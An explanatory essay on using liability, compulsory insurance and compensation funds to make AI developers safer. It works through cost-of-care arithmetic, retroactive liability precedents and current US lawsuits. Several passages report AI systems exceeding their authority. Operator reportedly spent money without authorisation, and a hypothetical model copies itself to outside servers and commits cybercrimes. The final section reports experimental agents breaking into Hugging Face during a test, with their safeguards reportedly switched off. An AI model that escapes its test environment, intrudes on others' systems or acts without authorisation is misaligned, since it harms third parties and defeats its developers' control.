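# Liability, insurance and compensation funds as AI safety measures that work after harm occurs

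## How can paying for harm afterwards make AI safer beforehand?

Liability, compulsory insurance and compensation funds determine who pays when an activity harms someone. They operate after the harm (*ex post*), whereas licences and mandatory safety tests operate before it (*ex ante*). The argument for treating *ex post* tools as AI safety measures is that a company that expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to spend money now on preventing one.

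Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, and a court usually enforces it after the victim sues. Under compulsory insurance, a company must buy a policy that would pay such claims before it can carry on an activity, and the insurer charges a premium for taking on the risk. A compensation fund pays victims from money raised by a levy, a tax or industry contributions. Some proposals for AI combine several of these. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), which summarizes a talk by the law professor Gabriel Weil, describes a framework that combines liability without proof of fault, insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, and extra damages for risks too large to insure.

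### Parties and legal terms

The developer of an AI system trains the model or releases it. The deployer puts the model to use, for example a bank that answers customers through a chatbot, and the user gives the system instructions. One company can be both developer and deployer. Sometimes the harm falls on the user. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), mentions a report that OpenAI's experimental agent Operator spent a person's money without authorisation. The harm can also fall on an outside victim, who never bought or used the system. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, imagines a model that copies itself to outside servers while its developer is still testing it, and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

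People harmed by a product they didn't buy depend on the law more than customers do. Customers who understand a product's risks will pay less for a dangerous one, which gives the seller some reason to make it safe even without a court case. *Liability for Accidents* (2008), a survey by Shavell, a Harvard economist of law, adds that this pressure weakens when customers misjudge the risks. A patient whose hospital loses power in a cyberattack can't apply this pressure at all, because the patient wasn't a customer. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a commercial interest in the subject, also finds that liability matters less where the victims are customers.

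Lawyers call a civil wrong of this sort a tort, and a victim who sues over one normally asks for money, called damages. Compensatory damages cover the victim's actual loss. Punitive damages are an additional sum meant to punish or deter, and American courts reserve them for outrageous conduct, such as reckless indifference to other people's rights.

Whether the victim wins depends on the rule of liability. Under negligence, the defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* quotes California's standard instructions, which tell jurors to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003)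 contrasts driving, to which courts traditionally apply negligence, with blasting, to which they apply strict liability. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* uses dynamite and a neighbour's pet tiger as examples of strict liability, and argues for treating frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, in much the same way. For now, ordinary negligence is the only rule that clearly covers AI developers in the United States, according to Ramakrishnan. An article in Lawfare explains that a company owes this duty of care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, even without a contract.

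### Compensating victims and deterring carelessness

People who favour making AI companies pay for harm often want both to compensate victims and to make companies more careful, but a policy can achieve either aim without the other.

New Zealand replaced much of its tort law with a common fund that compensates accident victims without lawsuits. If a country paid AI victims from general taxation, or from a levy that charged every developer the same amount, it could compensate them all promptly without making developers any more careful. Ramakrishnan cites a similar 2019 proposal by Jin Yoshikawa to replace most lawsuits over AI injuries with universal no-fault social insurance.

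A rule can also deter harm without compensating victims. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) considers a rule under which injurers pay the state for the harm they cause and victims bear their own losses. Injurers pay as much as they would if the money went to victims, so they have the same reason to be careful. A perfectly working negligence rule has a similar effect, because every company takes reasonable care to avoid liability and nobody owes anything to the victims of the accidents that still happen.

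The distinction matters for policy because compensating victims through lawsuits costs far more than doing so through ordinary insurance. Several estimates that Shavell cites put the expense of lawsuits, including the litigants' time, at a dollar or more for each dollar that reaches a victim. If compensation were the only goal, he argues, it would be best to drop liability and rely on insurance, so the justification for liability must lie largely in the incentives it creates. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a rival school of philosophers who think tort law expresses moral principles about wrongs and duties, whatever its effect on accident rates. Shavell grants that people care about a wrongdoer making amends, but leaves the idea out of his analysis for convenience. For AI safety, though, the relevant aim is deterrence, so a fund that fully compensated every victim would still not be a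 safety measure unless careless companies paid more into it.

### The model of care

The standard account of deterrence is a small piece of arithmetic. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *L* the loss if the accident happens. Society's expected cost is the sum

*x* + *p(x)L*.

The best level of care minimises this sum. A company that faces no liability pays only *x*, so it sets *x* at zero. Under strict liability, it also pays *L* whenever the accident happens. Its expected cost then equals the same sum, so minimising its own cost also minimises society's. J. P. Brown first proved this in 1973, along with the matching result for negligence.

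Take an invented AI developer whose model could cause a disaster costing $20 billion. It can choose among three levels of care.

| Level of care | Yearly spending on care | Yearly chance of disaster | Expected yearly harm | Total expected yearly cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | 2% | $400 million | $400 million |
| Standard | $50 million | 1% | $200 million | $250 million |
| High | $150 million | 0.4% | $80 million | $230 million |

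"Expected" here means an average weighted by probability. With standard care, the company would pay nothing for harm in most years and $20 billion in a rare year, which would average $200 million a year over a very long run of identical years. The model assumes the company is risk-neutral, meaning it treats a 1% chance of losing $20 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $200 million. A company more averse to large losses would have a stronger reason to take care.

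If the company must pay in full for the harm it causes, it chooses high care. Moving from no care to standard care costs $50 million and saves $200 million in expected payments. Moving from standard to high care costs another $100 million and saves $120 million. With no liability, the company considers only what it spends on care, so it spends nothing and leaves other people facing $400 million a year in expected harm.

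Full liability does not lead to the greatest possible safety. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) gives an example in which an accident causes a loss of 100. Moderate care costs 3 and cuts the risk from 15% to 10%, while high care costs 6 and cuts it to 8%. The injurer chooses moderate care because its cost plus the expected loss is 13, compared with 14 for high care. The AI developer likewise stops at a 0.4% yearly risk, or roughly a 4% chance of disaster over a decade. Whether that is tolerable depends on whether $20 billion accounts for everything that would be lost.

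The same table can be used to compare insurance and compensation funds. An insurer that can see how careful the company is would charge a fair premium (ignoring overheads) of $400 million for no care, $200 million for standard care or $80 million for high care, and the company would again do best with high care. An insurer that can't see this has to charge the same premium in every case, so a fully insured company gains nothing by spending on care. Economists call this moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears the loss. A compensation fund with a flat levy of, say, $100 million a year adds the same amount to every row. If the fund replaces liability, the company pays $100 million with no care, $150 million with standard care and $250 million with high care, so it chooses no care.

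In theory, the advantage of strict liability is that the government needs to know very little. A regulator who writes a safety standard or sets a tax on risky models needs an estimate of *p(x)*. Shavell (2011) observes in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* that liability requires only that injurers pay for the harm that occurs. The estimating is left to the company. That suits the AI industry because, according to Ramakrishnan, society already relies heavily on developers to discover the risks. But he also warns that a company that investigates a danger creates records that a victim's lawyer can later use against it, so the threat of a lawsuit can discourage it from looking.

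Under negligence, a company that meets the standard of care pays nothing for the harm it causes. If courts set that standard at high care, the company compares $150 million for high care with $250 million and $400 million for the other options, and makes the same choice as before. Courts need more information than under strict liability, since they must work out the right level of care and then observe what the company did. Even when the company is careful, other people bear $80 million a year in expected harm. Suppose the project earns $200 million a year before safety costs. Its full cost to society is $230 million, so under strict liability it would lose money and the company would drop it. Under negligence, the company would make $50 million and go ahead. Shavell concludes that negligence permits too much of a risky activity even when everyone performs it carefully. Ramakrishnan doubts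 that this applies to AI, because a court can find that releasing a model was itself careless if the remaining risk was too large.

### What the result assumes

In the example, high care leaves the company only $20 million a year better off. This holds only if the victims can sue and prove their case, and if the company can pay, estimates the risk correctly, and expects a court to apply the law.

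Suppose a disaster leads to full payment only half the time, because victims often cannot trace the harm to a particular model or prove that the model caused it. The company's expected payments halve, and its total costs become $200 million with no care, $150 million with standard care and $190 million with high care, so it chooses standard care. With these figures, high care is cheapest for the company only if its chance of having to pay is above about 83%, and below 25% taking no care is cheapest. Courts can restore the incentive for high care by raising damages. If injurers pay for only a fraction *q* of the harm they cause, courts can award 1/*q* times the loss, or $40 billion when *q* is one half. On this reasoning, the size of punitive damages would depend on how often injurers escape paying, not on how badly the defendant behaved.

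Small harms can escape liability because nobody sues over a loss smaller than the cost of suing, even when a precaution costing a hundredth of the loss would have prevented it. The Operator incident may be an example, and ARI notes that the same failure of safeguards might have allowed much larger losses.

The company must also have $20 billion, or insurance for it, because a firm with less can lose only what it has. And it must judge the risks well, which may be the hardest condition to meet for AI. If the developer believed that high care would cut the yearly risk to 0.6%, instead of the true 0.4%, it would estimate the total cost of high care at $270 million and choose standard care. Nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented AI disaster that precisely. Trout suspects that developers tend to underestimate the risk, because he finds the industry young, full of venture-backed start-ups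 and prone to overconfidence. He also lists competition for market share and the hope of a government bailout among the things that distort developers' judgment.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell argues that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct regulation as well as liability. The factors he uses to decide between the two include inability to pay for harm and the chance of escaping suit. How much real companies respond to the threat of lawsuits is an empirical question that can't be answered by the arithmetic alone.

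Finally, the company's incentive depends on the law it expects a judge to apply, because it chooses its level of care before anything has gone wrong, perhaps years before the case reaches court. If its managers think that courts will never enforce a liability statute, the statute gives them no incentive to take more care, even if it has been in force for a decade.

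## Can a liability law still work if it is passed after a capability has spread?

Some safety rules, such as licences, export controls and bans on releasing a model, only work if a government adopts them early, because they keep a dangerous capability from people who don't yet have it. If only one company has a model that can find and exploit flaws in hospital software, a rule about who may use it protects every hospital. Once ten companies have trained similar models, the rule must bind all ten. If one of them publishes its model's weights (the trained parameters, which anyone can then download and run), the rule no longer keeps the capability from anyone determined to have it.

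A liability law applies when harm occurs, whoever holds the capability. Legislators don't have to predict when models will become dangerous, because nobody owes anything until someone gets hurt, and the amount owed then grows with the damage. They don't have to choose the safeguards either. In Filan's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, Weil calls not having to specify safeguards the key advantage of liability, since even the leading developers don't know how to build safe systems. If a developer sees a one-in-a-million chance that a new model will cause human extinction, he wants it to wait six months for better tools to inspect the model. A regulator could sensibly order that delay only if it knew about the risk and had reason to think that waiting would help.

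Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that regulators also have to estimate a model's risk before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury considers a specific failure that has already happened. Liability may cost less to enforce, too. Shavell points out in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that courts check a company's care only after an accident, while inspectors must also check companies that never harm anyone. That saving could be large when thousands of businesses run copies of the same model.

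Compulsory insurance requires more foresight because the legislature has to decide how much coverage to mandate. Weil suggests in Filan's interview that a regulator estimate the worst harm a system could do and set the required coverage to match, but that estimate involves much of the forecasting that liability was supposed to avoid.

Some regulation can also work when it is passed late. If ten companies run dangerous models on their own servers, a legislature can still require all ten to test and monitor them. Delay weakens rules about access the most, especially once model weights are public, but public weights also reduce what a liability law can influence.

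### A model released two years before the law

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights in year 0. In year 2, a legislature makes AI developers strictly liable for harm their models cause. In year 3, a criminal uses a downloaded copy to write a computer worm that does $2 billion of damage.

An example with invented figures helps show what the law can and can't change. Suppose that in year 0 the chance of such a disaster in year 3 was 4%. Three percentage points came from copies that strangers would download, and one came from the version that the developer runs on its own servers. Testing the model and training out the dangerous skill before release would have cost $20 million and cut the total chance to 1%, reducing expected harm by $60 million. The developer skipped the testing because it faced no liability.

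When the law takes effect in year 2, the developer still controls its own servers. If monitoring them costs $5 million and removes that one percentage point of risk, saving $20 million in expected damages, the developer will now do it. It can also add safeguards to the next update or hold the update back. Businesses that run downloaded copies have a similar reason to supervise them if the law covers deployers. But nobody can recall the copies, and the threat of a lawsuit won't make the criminal install safeguards, so the risk falls only from 4% to 3%. For a model released in year 4, however, the law would already be in force before release.

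The developer might have chosen differently in year 0 if it had expected the law. Let *r* be its estimate of the chance that a future law would cover its release. Testing would have cost $20 million and saved it *r* × $60 million in expected damages, so testing would have been worthwhile if *r* exceeded one third. Weil relies on this effect when he writes that "it is the expectation of liability, not the actual damage awards," that shapes companies' decisions. He still wants legislatures to settle the rules before the first cases arise, and in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) he proposed announcing credibly, in advance, that strict liability and punitive damages would be available.

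A developer already owes an ordinary duty of care when it releases a model, even if no AI liability statute exists yet. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) give the example of a criminal who builds a worm with a model whose developer released it without checking how people might misuse it. A court hearing such a case three years after the release could ask whether the release was careless, even if the legislature had done nothing. They add that courts may disagree about whether a developer should be liable for a stranger's crime. A late statute can remove that doubt for future releases, and it can replace negligence with strict liability.

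### Laws that reach back

The legislature in year 2 can write the law to cover only models released after it passes, or to cover any harm that happens after it passes, regardless of when the developer released the model. The second version would make the developer pay for the worm in year 3.

The US Superfund statute of 1980 is a well-known precedent for retroactive liability. Congress passed it to make polluters pay for cleaning up old hazardous waste sites. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Superfund Liability*, companies can owe money for things they did before the statute existed. Liability is strict, so a company can't defend itself by showing that it followed industry standards. It is also joint and several, so one company may have to pay for the entire cleanup when nobody can separate the harm that each party caused. The statute covers a site's current owners,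 its owners at the time of the dumping, the companies that produced the waste or arranged its disposal, and those that transported it.

Superfund can make people safer even when it bills a company in 1990 for waste from 1970. The bill can't change how carefully the company handled the waste, but buried waste stays dangerous and can be dug up. EPA notes that the mere possibility of a leak can trigger liability, and that a liable company may have to carry out the cleanup itself. Published model weights are harder to clean up because the developer can't get the copies back. A developer liable for its old releases could still warn the makers of vulnerable software, or pay for defences against the misuse it expected. Much of the deterrent effect of a retroactive AI law would therefore be on other developers, who would learn that a future legislature might charge them for what they release today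 and would raise their estimate of *r* in the example above.

The Constitution limits how far back Congress can impose liability. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), the Supreme Court considered a 1992 law that charged coal companies for retired miners' health care. Eastern had left the coal industry in 1965, but the government assigned it premiums for more than 1,000 retired miners who had worked for it before 1966 (FindLaw, 1998). Eastern won five to four, but the five justices in the majority did not agree on a reason. Four held that the charge took Eastern's property in violation of the Fifth Amendment. Justice Kennedy instead found that the law violated due process, which protects people against arbitrary or fundamentally unfair laws. The four dissenters agreed with him that due process was the right test, but thought the law passed it.

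Companies facing Superfund claims soon tried to use the *Eastern* ruling. One of them, Puritan, had used the solvent PCE in its business and disposed of waste containing it. According to Justia's *Combined Prop./Greenbriar Partnership v. Morrow* (1999), Puritan sold that business in 1974, six years before Superfund took effect, and everyone agreed its disposal methods had been legal at the time. The court, in Virginia, nevertheless held that *Eastern* didn't undercut Superfund's retroactive liability, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Combined Properties/Greenbriar Ltd. Partnership v. Morrow* (1999). The Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Alcan Aluminum Corp* (1999) reports that a federal court in New York reached the same result that year in a case against an aluminium company.

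The laws differ in how they link the company to the harm. LexPlug's *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel Case Brief*, a summary for law students, describes the burden on Eastern as severe, extremely retroactive and unrelated to any commitment it had made or injury it had caused. Superfund defendants usually have some connection to the contaminated site or its waste. A developer whose own model caused the damage looks more like Puritan than like Eastern, and reaching back two years is modest compared with the 27 years between Eastern's departure from coal and the 1992 law. A compensation fund would be harder to defend if it made companies that had already left the AI industry pay for harm done by other people's models. These are only inferences from cases about waste and coal, and two trial courts can't settle how the Supreme Court would treat AI.

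A legislature that wants a liability law to cover past conduct also needs to make that clear. In *Ninth Ave. Remedial Group v. Fiberbond Corp* (1996), a Superfund case from Indiana reported in the Environmental Law Reporter, the court accepted that Congress can make a statute retroactive without using the word, provided its intention is clear from the statute's text or history. An AI law that didn't mention earlier releases could lead to years of argument over whether it covered them.

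### Other costs of delay

Lawsuits are slow even when the law is already in place. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that several years or even decades can pass between filing a claim and final judgment, and that most viable claims settle first, which gives judges few chances to develop the law. Weil answers that a statute can make the rules clear without waiting for judges. Even with clear rules, payment is still years away. A company that discounts future money at 10% a year treats $2 billion due in ten years as worth about $770 million today, unless it expects the court to add interest. However, Van der Merwe and colleagues also write that the prospect of a long and expensive lawsuit can itself make a company more careful.

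A compulsory insurance law faces a different delay, because it needs insurers who are willing to sell the policies. Insurers usually set prices from past claims, and a new capability has produced few or none. Van der Merwe and colleagues think insurers may be unable to cover some AI risks, because the size of those risks is deeply uncertain and the worst outcomes have no precedent. Weil considers an insurer's refusal useful, because a developer can't deploy a model if it can't get an affordable policy or enough capital from its investors to cover the risk. That works if the model hasn't been released yet. But if the weights have been public since year 0, refusing the developer a policy in year 2 may shut down the version on its own servers but won't stop the downloaded copies.

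Competition between developers creates harm that liability may never cover. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model's weights and Chinese companies learn enough from it to catch up with the leaders. Under pressure, OpenAI then moves faster, takes less care and releases a system that hurts people. OpenAI might have to pay, but Weil doesn't think any court could plausibly hold Meta liable for harm at the end of such a long chain of events. This gap is serious if the concern is the spread of capabilities, because the company that spread them would pay nothing for speeding up the race.

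The race to deploy can also favour the companies that most underestimate the danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare it to the "winner's curse" at an auction, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. A threat of damages won't restrain managers who are sure that nothing will go wrong.

Waiting to pass a liability law is most dangerous if the first serious accident is also the catastrophe. Weil would make developers pay for catastrophic risks when smaller accidents reveal them, but he concedes in *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) that this mechanism fails if such accidents are unlikely. A legislature that waits for an accident before passing any law also relies on the first one being survivable.

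A compensation fund that starts late can still pay victims, including people hurt before it existed. Superfund had both liability rules and a pool of money. Reed (1984) reviewed about two dozen early court decisions and found that the government reserved the money for emergencies and for sites where it could find no solvent company to pay. The table compares how delay affects liability, insurance and funds.

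| Tool | What its designers must know in advance | What it can still change if enacted late | What it can no longer change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liability | Who should pay and for which harms, but not when a capability will become dangerous | Monitoring, updates and future releases, plus efforts to limit harm from old models if the law covers them | The spread of weights that are already public, and release decisions by developers that expected no such law |
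| Compulsory insurance | How much cover to require, with enough evidence for insurers to set a price | Whether a company can launch a model or keep running one, and on what conditions | Copies run by people who ignore the requirement |
| Compensation fund | Who pays in, and how to measure risk if careless companies are to pay more | Payments to victims, and future care if the levy depends on it | Precautions that companies failed to take before the harm |

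### Gap-filler or centrepiece?

People who favour AI liability disagree about how much to rely on it. Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation over liability if they had to pick one, and they mainly want liability to fill the gap until good regulation exists. One of their reasons is that many victims could never bring a successful case. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never find out that AI was involved, and a court can't easily put a monetary value on the harm from a manipulated election.

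They would keep liability even after regulation is in place. An industry may find it harder to influence courts in many states than to influence a single agency, and the prospect of paying damages gives companies another reason to obey safety rules when inspectors can't easily check compliance.

Weil, replying to them, puts liability at the centre. He thinks the main problem is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for those risks, and that liability addresses this directly. Regulators can require safety practices that everyone already understands, but he thinks they are badly placed to make companies look for new ones. A company that will pay for any harm it causes has a reason to look for better safeguards even if no rule mentions them. He would also accept regulation, provided the statute creating it expressly preserved people's right to sue.

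In *The limits of liability*, Weil identifies problems that this approach does not solve. Developers have too little reason to fund safety research that their rivals can copy, so he suggests prizes and subsidies to encourage it. He also warns that development may move to countries with weaker liability laws, and that the threat of damages has little effect on government officials, who respond more to political than financial incentives.

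Those concessions bring the two positions closer. Both want legislatures to clarify the law, and neither would abolish regulation or lawsuits. They differ over what to do while nobody knows how to make powerful models safe. Weil thinks this ignorance is a reason not to rely on rules written by regulators, who know less than the companies. Van der Merwe and his co-authors worry about relying on each company's own judgment of the danger, and would require every developer of a sufficiently powerful model to take certain precautions, whatever it believes about the danger.

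Ramakrishnan, one of those co-authors, has since taken a stronger line, calling liability alone inadequate and in some respects perverse in his 2026 article, because it discourages developers from investigating risks. He describes *ex ante* regulation as urgently required. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, instead proposes that private bodies authorised by the government certify developers that choose to take part. Those developers would receive protection from tort liability when customers misused their models. Van der Merwe and colleagues had warned in general terms that such a bargain gives companies less reason to do more than the standard requires, and could freeze safety practices while the field is still young.

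### Shavell's four criteria

In a 1984 paper, Shavell offered a way to judge such disputes by comparing liability and regulation on four points: whether companies or the authorities know more about the risk, whether companies can pay for the harm they cause, how likely they are to escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, turns the first three into mathematics. He takes the sum of spending on care and expected harm, *x* + *p(x)L*, and adds the company's assets, *y*, and the chance *q* that someone sues after an accident. Under liability, the company minimises

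*x* + *p(x)* · *q* · min(*L*, *y*),

where min(*L*, *y*) is the smaller of the loss and the assets. A low *q* or *y* therefore weakens the incentive to take care. A regulator has a different weakness in the model. It doesn't know how much harm each company could do, so it sets one standard for everybody, which is too strict for safe companies and too lax for dangerous ones.

An invented example shows why a government might want both. An accident would cost $1 billion at developer A and $9 billion at developer B. At either company, the yearly chance of an accident is 5% with no care, 2% with standard care costing $20 million a year, and 1% with high care costing $60 million a year. Victims sue half the time. The combined yearly cost of precautions and expected harm is lowest, at $190 million, when A takes standard care and B takes high care.

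| Policy | Combined yearly cost if both companies can pay in full | Combined yearly cost if each has only $3 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liability alone | $200 million | $250 million |
| A rule requiring high care from both, without liability | $220 million | $220 million |
| A rule requiring standard care, plus liability | $190 million | $240 million |

If both companies can pay in full, liability alone leads B to take high care, but A takes none because it expects to avoid paying half of the damages for harm it causes. Under regulation alone, a regulator who can't tell the companies apart does best by requiring high care from both, which wastes money at A. Combining liability with regulation allows a milder rule that brings A up to standard care, while the threat of damages still leads B to take more.

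If each company has only $3 billion, B ignores most of the harm it could do and takes only standard care. The strict rule then gives the lowest cost, and adding liability to it changes nothing. Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), the published version of his model, concludes that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is generally an advantage.

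For AI, the knowledge criterion favours liability, at least while developers understand their models better than any agency does, but less so if they underestimate the danger. In an extension of the 1983 model, Shavell shows that such mistakes widen the gap between the care companies take and what they should take, and that a regulator with better information can correct for them. Whether a company can pay depends on the size of the harm. Weil told Filan that he understood insurance policies to top out at around $10 billion. The disasters that worry him most could cost far more. The third criterion counts against liability where victims can't trace harm to a model, while the fourth favours it because it costs less to enforce.

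When a model passes from a few large developers to thousands of people running their own copies, the people making decisions about safety tend to know less about it, have less money and be harder to identify. All three changes weaken liability, although inspecting every user would be expensive too. Shavell's criteria therefore support Weil's approach best where a solvent developer still runs its own model and victims can trace the harm to it. They support van der Merwe and his co-authors on disasters that no company could pay for, and on the decision to publish weights, which a government can influence most before publication. Weil partly agrees, saying that some direct regulation of open releases may be warranted because no court would make a developer pay for helping its rivals catch up.

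## What can AI developers be made to pay for today?

Congress had not passed a federal AI law when it recessed for the November 2026 elections, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Americans hurt by an AI system therefore sue mainly under state law, using rules that judges developed for careless driving and faulty machinery. Most claim negligence, product liability or both.

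### Negligence and product liability

A victim who claims negligence has to prove that the developer owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the injury, and that the law compensates that kind of loss. Weil expects many AI cases to fail on the question of reasonable care. Suppose a developer gives a new model all the standard safety training and testing, and a user then tricks the model into running a massive internet scam. Weil thinks the developer would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. He argues that courts look for a missed precaution. After a car accident, for example, they ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Ramakrishnan's reading is more generous to victims because it allows that the release itself can be careless.

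Under product liability, a manufacturer that sells a defective product must compensate the people it injures, including bystanders. The defect can be an error in making one item, a flaw in the design of the whole line, or a missing warning. This is a form of strict liability, but the victim must still prove the defect. For a defective design, many states require evidence that a reasonable alternative would have been safer at an acceptable cost. A company that overlooked such an alternative looks much like a careless one, so product liability claims over design often involve similar arguments to negligence claims. The strict liability that Weil wants for frontier models wouldn't require a defect.

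Product liability can still be expensive for a developer. Rinkerman (2026), in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, notes that courts have awarded punitive damages against manufacturers that knew of a danger and failed to warn people, and against those that knew of an increased risk from their product and didn't study it adequately. A developer that released a model after skipping tests for a danger it suspected could fit the second description.

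### Is a chatbot a product?

Product liability claims against AI developers depend on whether a model counts as a product. Courts have usually said that ideas and information don't. In 1991, a federal appeals court refused to treat a mushroom guide as a product after two readers relied on it and ate poisonous mushrooms. Rinkerman cites a later case in which a mother claimed that the video game *Mortal Kombat* had inspired a player to stab her son. The court dismissed her product claim because the alleged harm came from the game's ideas.

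*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known test of this rule for AI. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide after forming an intense attachment to a chatbot on the Character.AI app. She sued the company, its two founders and Google. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protects speech from such lawsuits, and that product liability doesn't cover services or intangible ideas.

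In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in central Florida, let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it. She relied partly on a Florida ruling in a case where a person hit by a Lyft driver had blamed the design of Lyft's app. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component, because Garcia alleged that Google had supplied technology and computing power and had helped integrate its models into the app. Garcia could separately pursue a claim that Google had aided the wrongdoing, because she alleged that Google's internal reports had revealed the dangers of the underlying model.

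The ruling suggests that suppliers as well as app makers may have to pay, but it is a weak precedent. Judge Conway assumed Garcia's allegations were true in order to decide whether the claims could proceed. Other courts don't have to follow her ruling, and the parties settled in January 2026, on largely undisclosed terms, before any appeals court could review her reasoning.

Her distinction between design and ideas is also hard to apply to a language model, because its design consists largely of training that determines what it will write. If a model gives a terrorist accurate instructions for making a pathogen, the developer could argue that the instructions are information, like the mushroom guide, while a victim could argue that the developer designed a system that fails to refuse such requests. The case is easier when an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) breaks into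 a hospital's network, because the harm comes from what the system did and not from anything that someone read.

Another possible defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from being treated as the publisher of other people's content. But a chatbot writes its own answers, and Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have rejected the defence for chatbots.

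### The lawsuits over suicide and violence

Families have filed many more suits since Garcia's. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son to take his own life. OpenAI denied responsibility. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, the company argued that any harm was due at least partly to Adam's misuse or unforeseeable use of the product. This is an argument about causation, and developers can make some version of it whenever a user's decision comes between the model and the injury.

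Seven more suits followed in California's state courts that year, according to Rinkerman. Many of the California cases now form a single coordinated proceeding, No. 5431. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation that had already filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI, filed four more on October 14, 2026. It expects them to join the coordinated proceeding. One is a negligence claim over the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026). Two weeks later, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer, sued over advice that allegedly led her to reduce her epilepsy medication. *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* (Sen) reports OpenAI's reply that the case involved an older version of ChatGPT and that newer ones are better at recognising emergencies.

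Most of these victims were users, but the cases closest to the disasters that concern AI safety researchers are those in which someone other than the user died. According to one lawsuit, ChatGPT worsened the delusions of Stein-Erik Soelberg, a Connecticut man who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. Vandana Joshi filed another lawsuit after her husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. She alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the accused gunman and helped him plan, and that OpenAI had no proper system for alerting a human to conversations like his.

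Joshi's complaint, which Rinkerman summarizes, combines negligence and product liability with a claim of negligent entrustment. That doctrine normally covers people who give something dangerous to someone unfit to use it, such as a car owner who lends his car to a drunk friend. Joshi argues that OpenAI carelessly let the gunman keep his access when it could have suspended his account. The theory suits models that run on their developer's servers, since a developer can't cut off someone using a downloaded copy.

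State governments have begun to sue too. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against the company on the same day in October. The eight mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety, particularly to parents, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. They also make allegations closer to AI safety, saying that OpenAI rushed out models with too little testing and abandoned a pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research. Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Because the main accusation is deception, a developer could address much of it by promising less, without making its models safer.

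### When a developer's own agents break in

In July 2026, experimental versions of OpenAI's models reached the public internet during a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This ought to be an easy case for liability. No customer had asked for the attack and no criminal had stolen the models, so the usual argument about whether to blame the developer or the user doesn't arise.

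Hugging Face, the most obvious victim, had the most obvious reason to sue OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked for complete records of what the models had done and $100 million worth of computing power, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). It is unclear whether OpenAI has provided any of this.

If Hugging Face did sue, each of the usual claims would be difficult. Product liability generally covers products that a company has sold or distributed, but these were experimental models in a test. Negligence fits the facts better, but American courts usually refuse to award damages for purely financial losses caused by a stranger's carelessness. California's Supreme Court applied that rule in 2019 to businesses that lost customers during a gas leak near Los Angeles. Hugging Face would have to show that the intrusion damaged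 its property, which might include its data, and didn't just take up staff time.

The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, lets victims sue for their losses, but Congress wrote it with human hackers in mind. It covers someone who intentionally enters a computer without permission, or who knowingly sends it harmful code and intends the damage. A company is normally treated as intending what its employees intend, so if OpenAI's engineers intended only for the agents to complete a test, OpenAI didn't intend to enter Hugging Face's computers. The agents may have broken in deliberately, in some sense, but the law doesn't recognise an AI system as a person whose intentions count. The statute also rules out civil suits for negligent software design, which is probably the most natural description of what went wrong.

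The first lawsuit over the attack came from an outside public interest law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which sued OpenAI in California on September 29. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, the group tries to get around the problem of intent by alleging that people at OpenAI caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness," the latter meaning that they deliberately avoided learning what they suspected. As evidence, the group cites the company's decision to switch off the agents' cyber safeguards and give them tasks they couldn't solve as intended.

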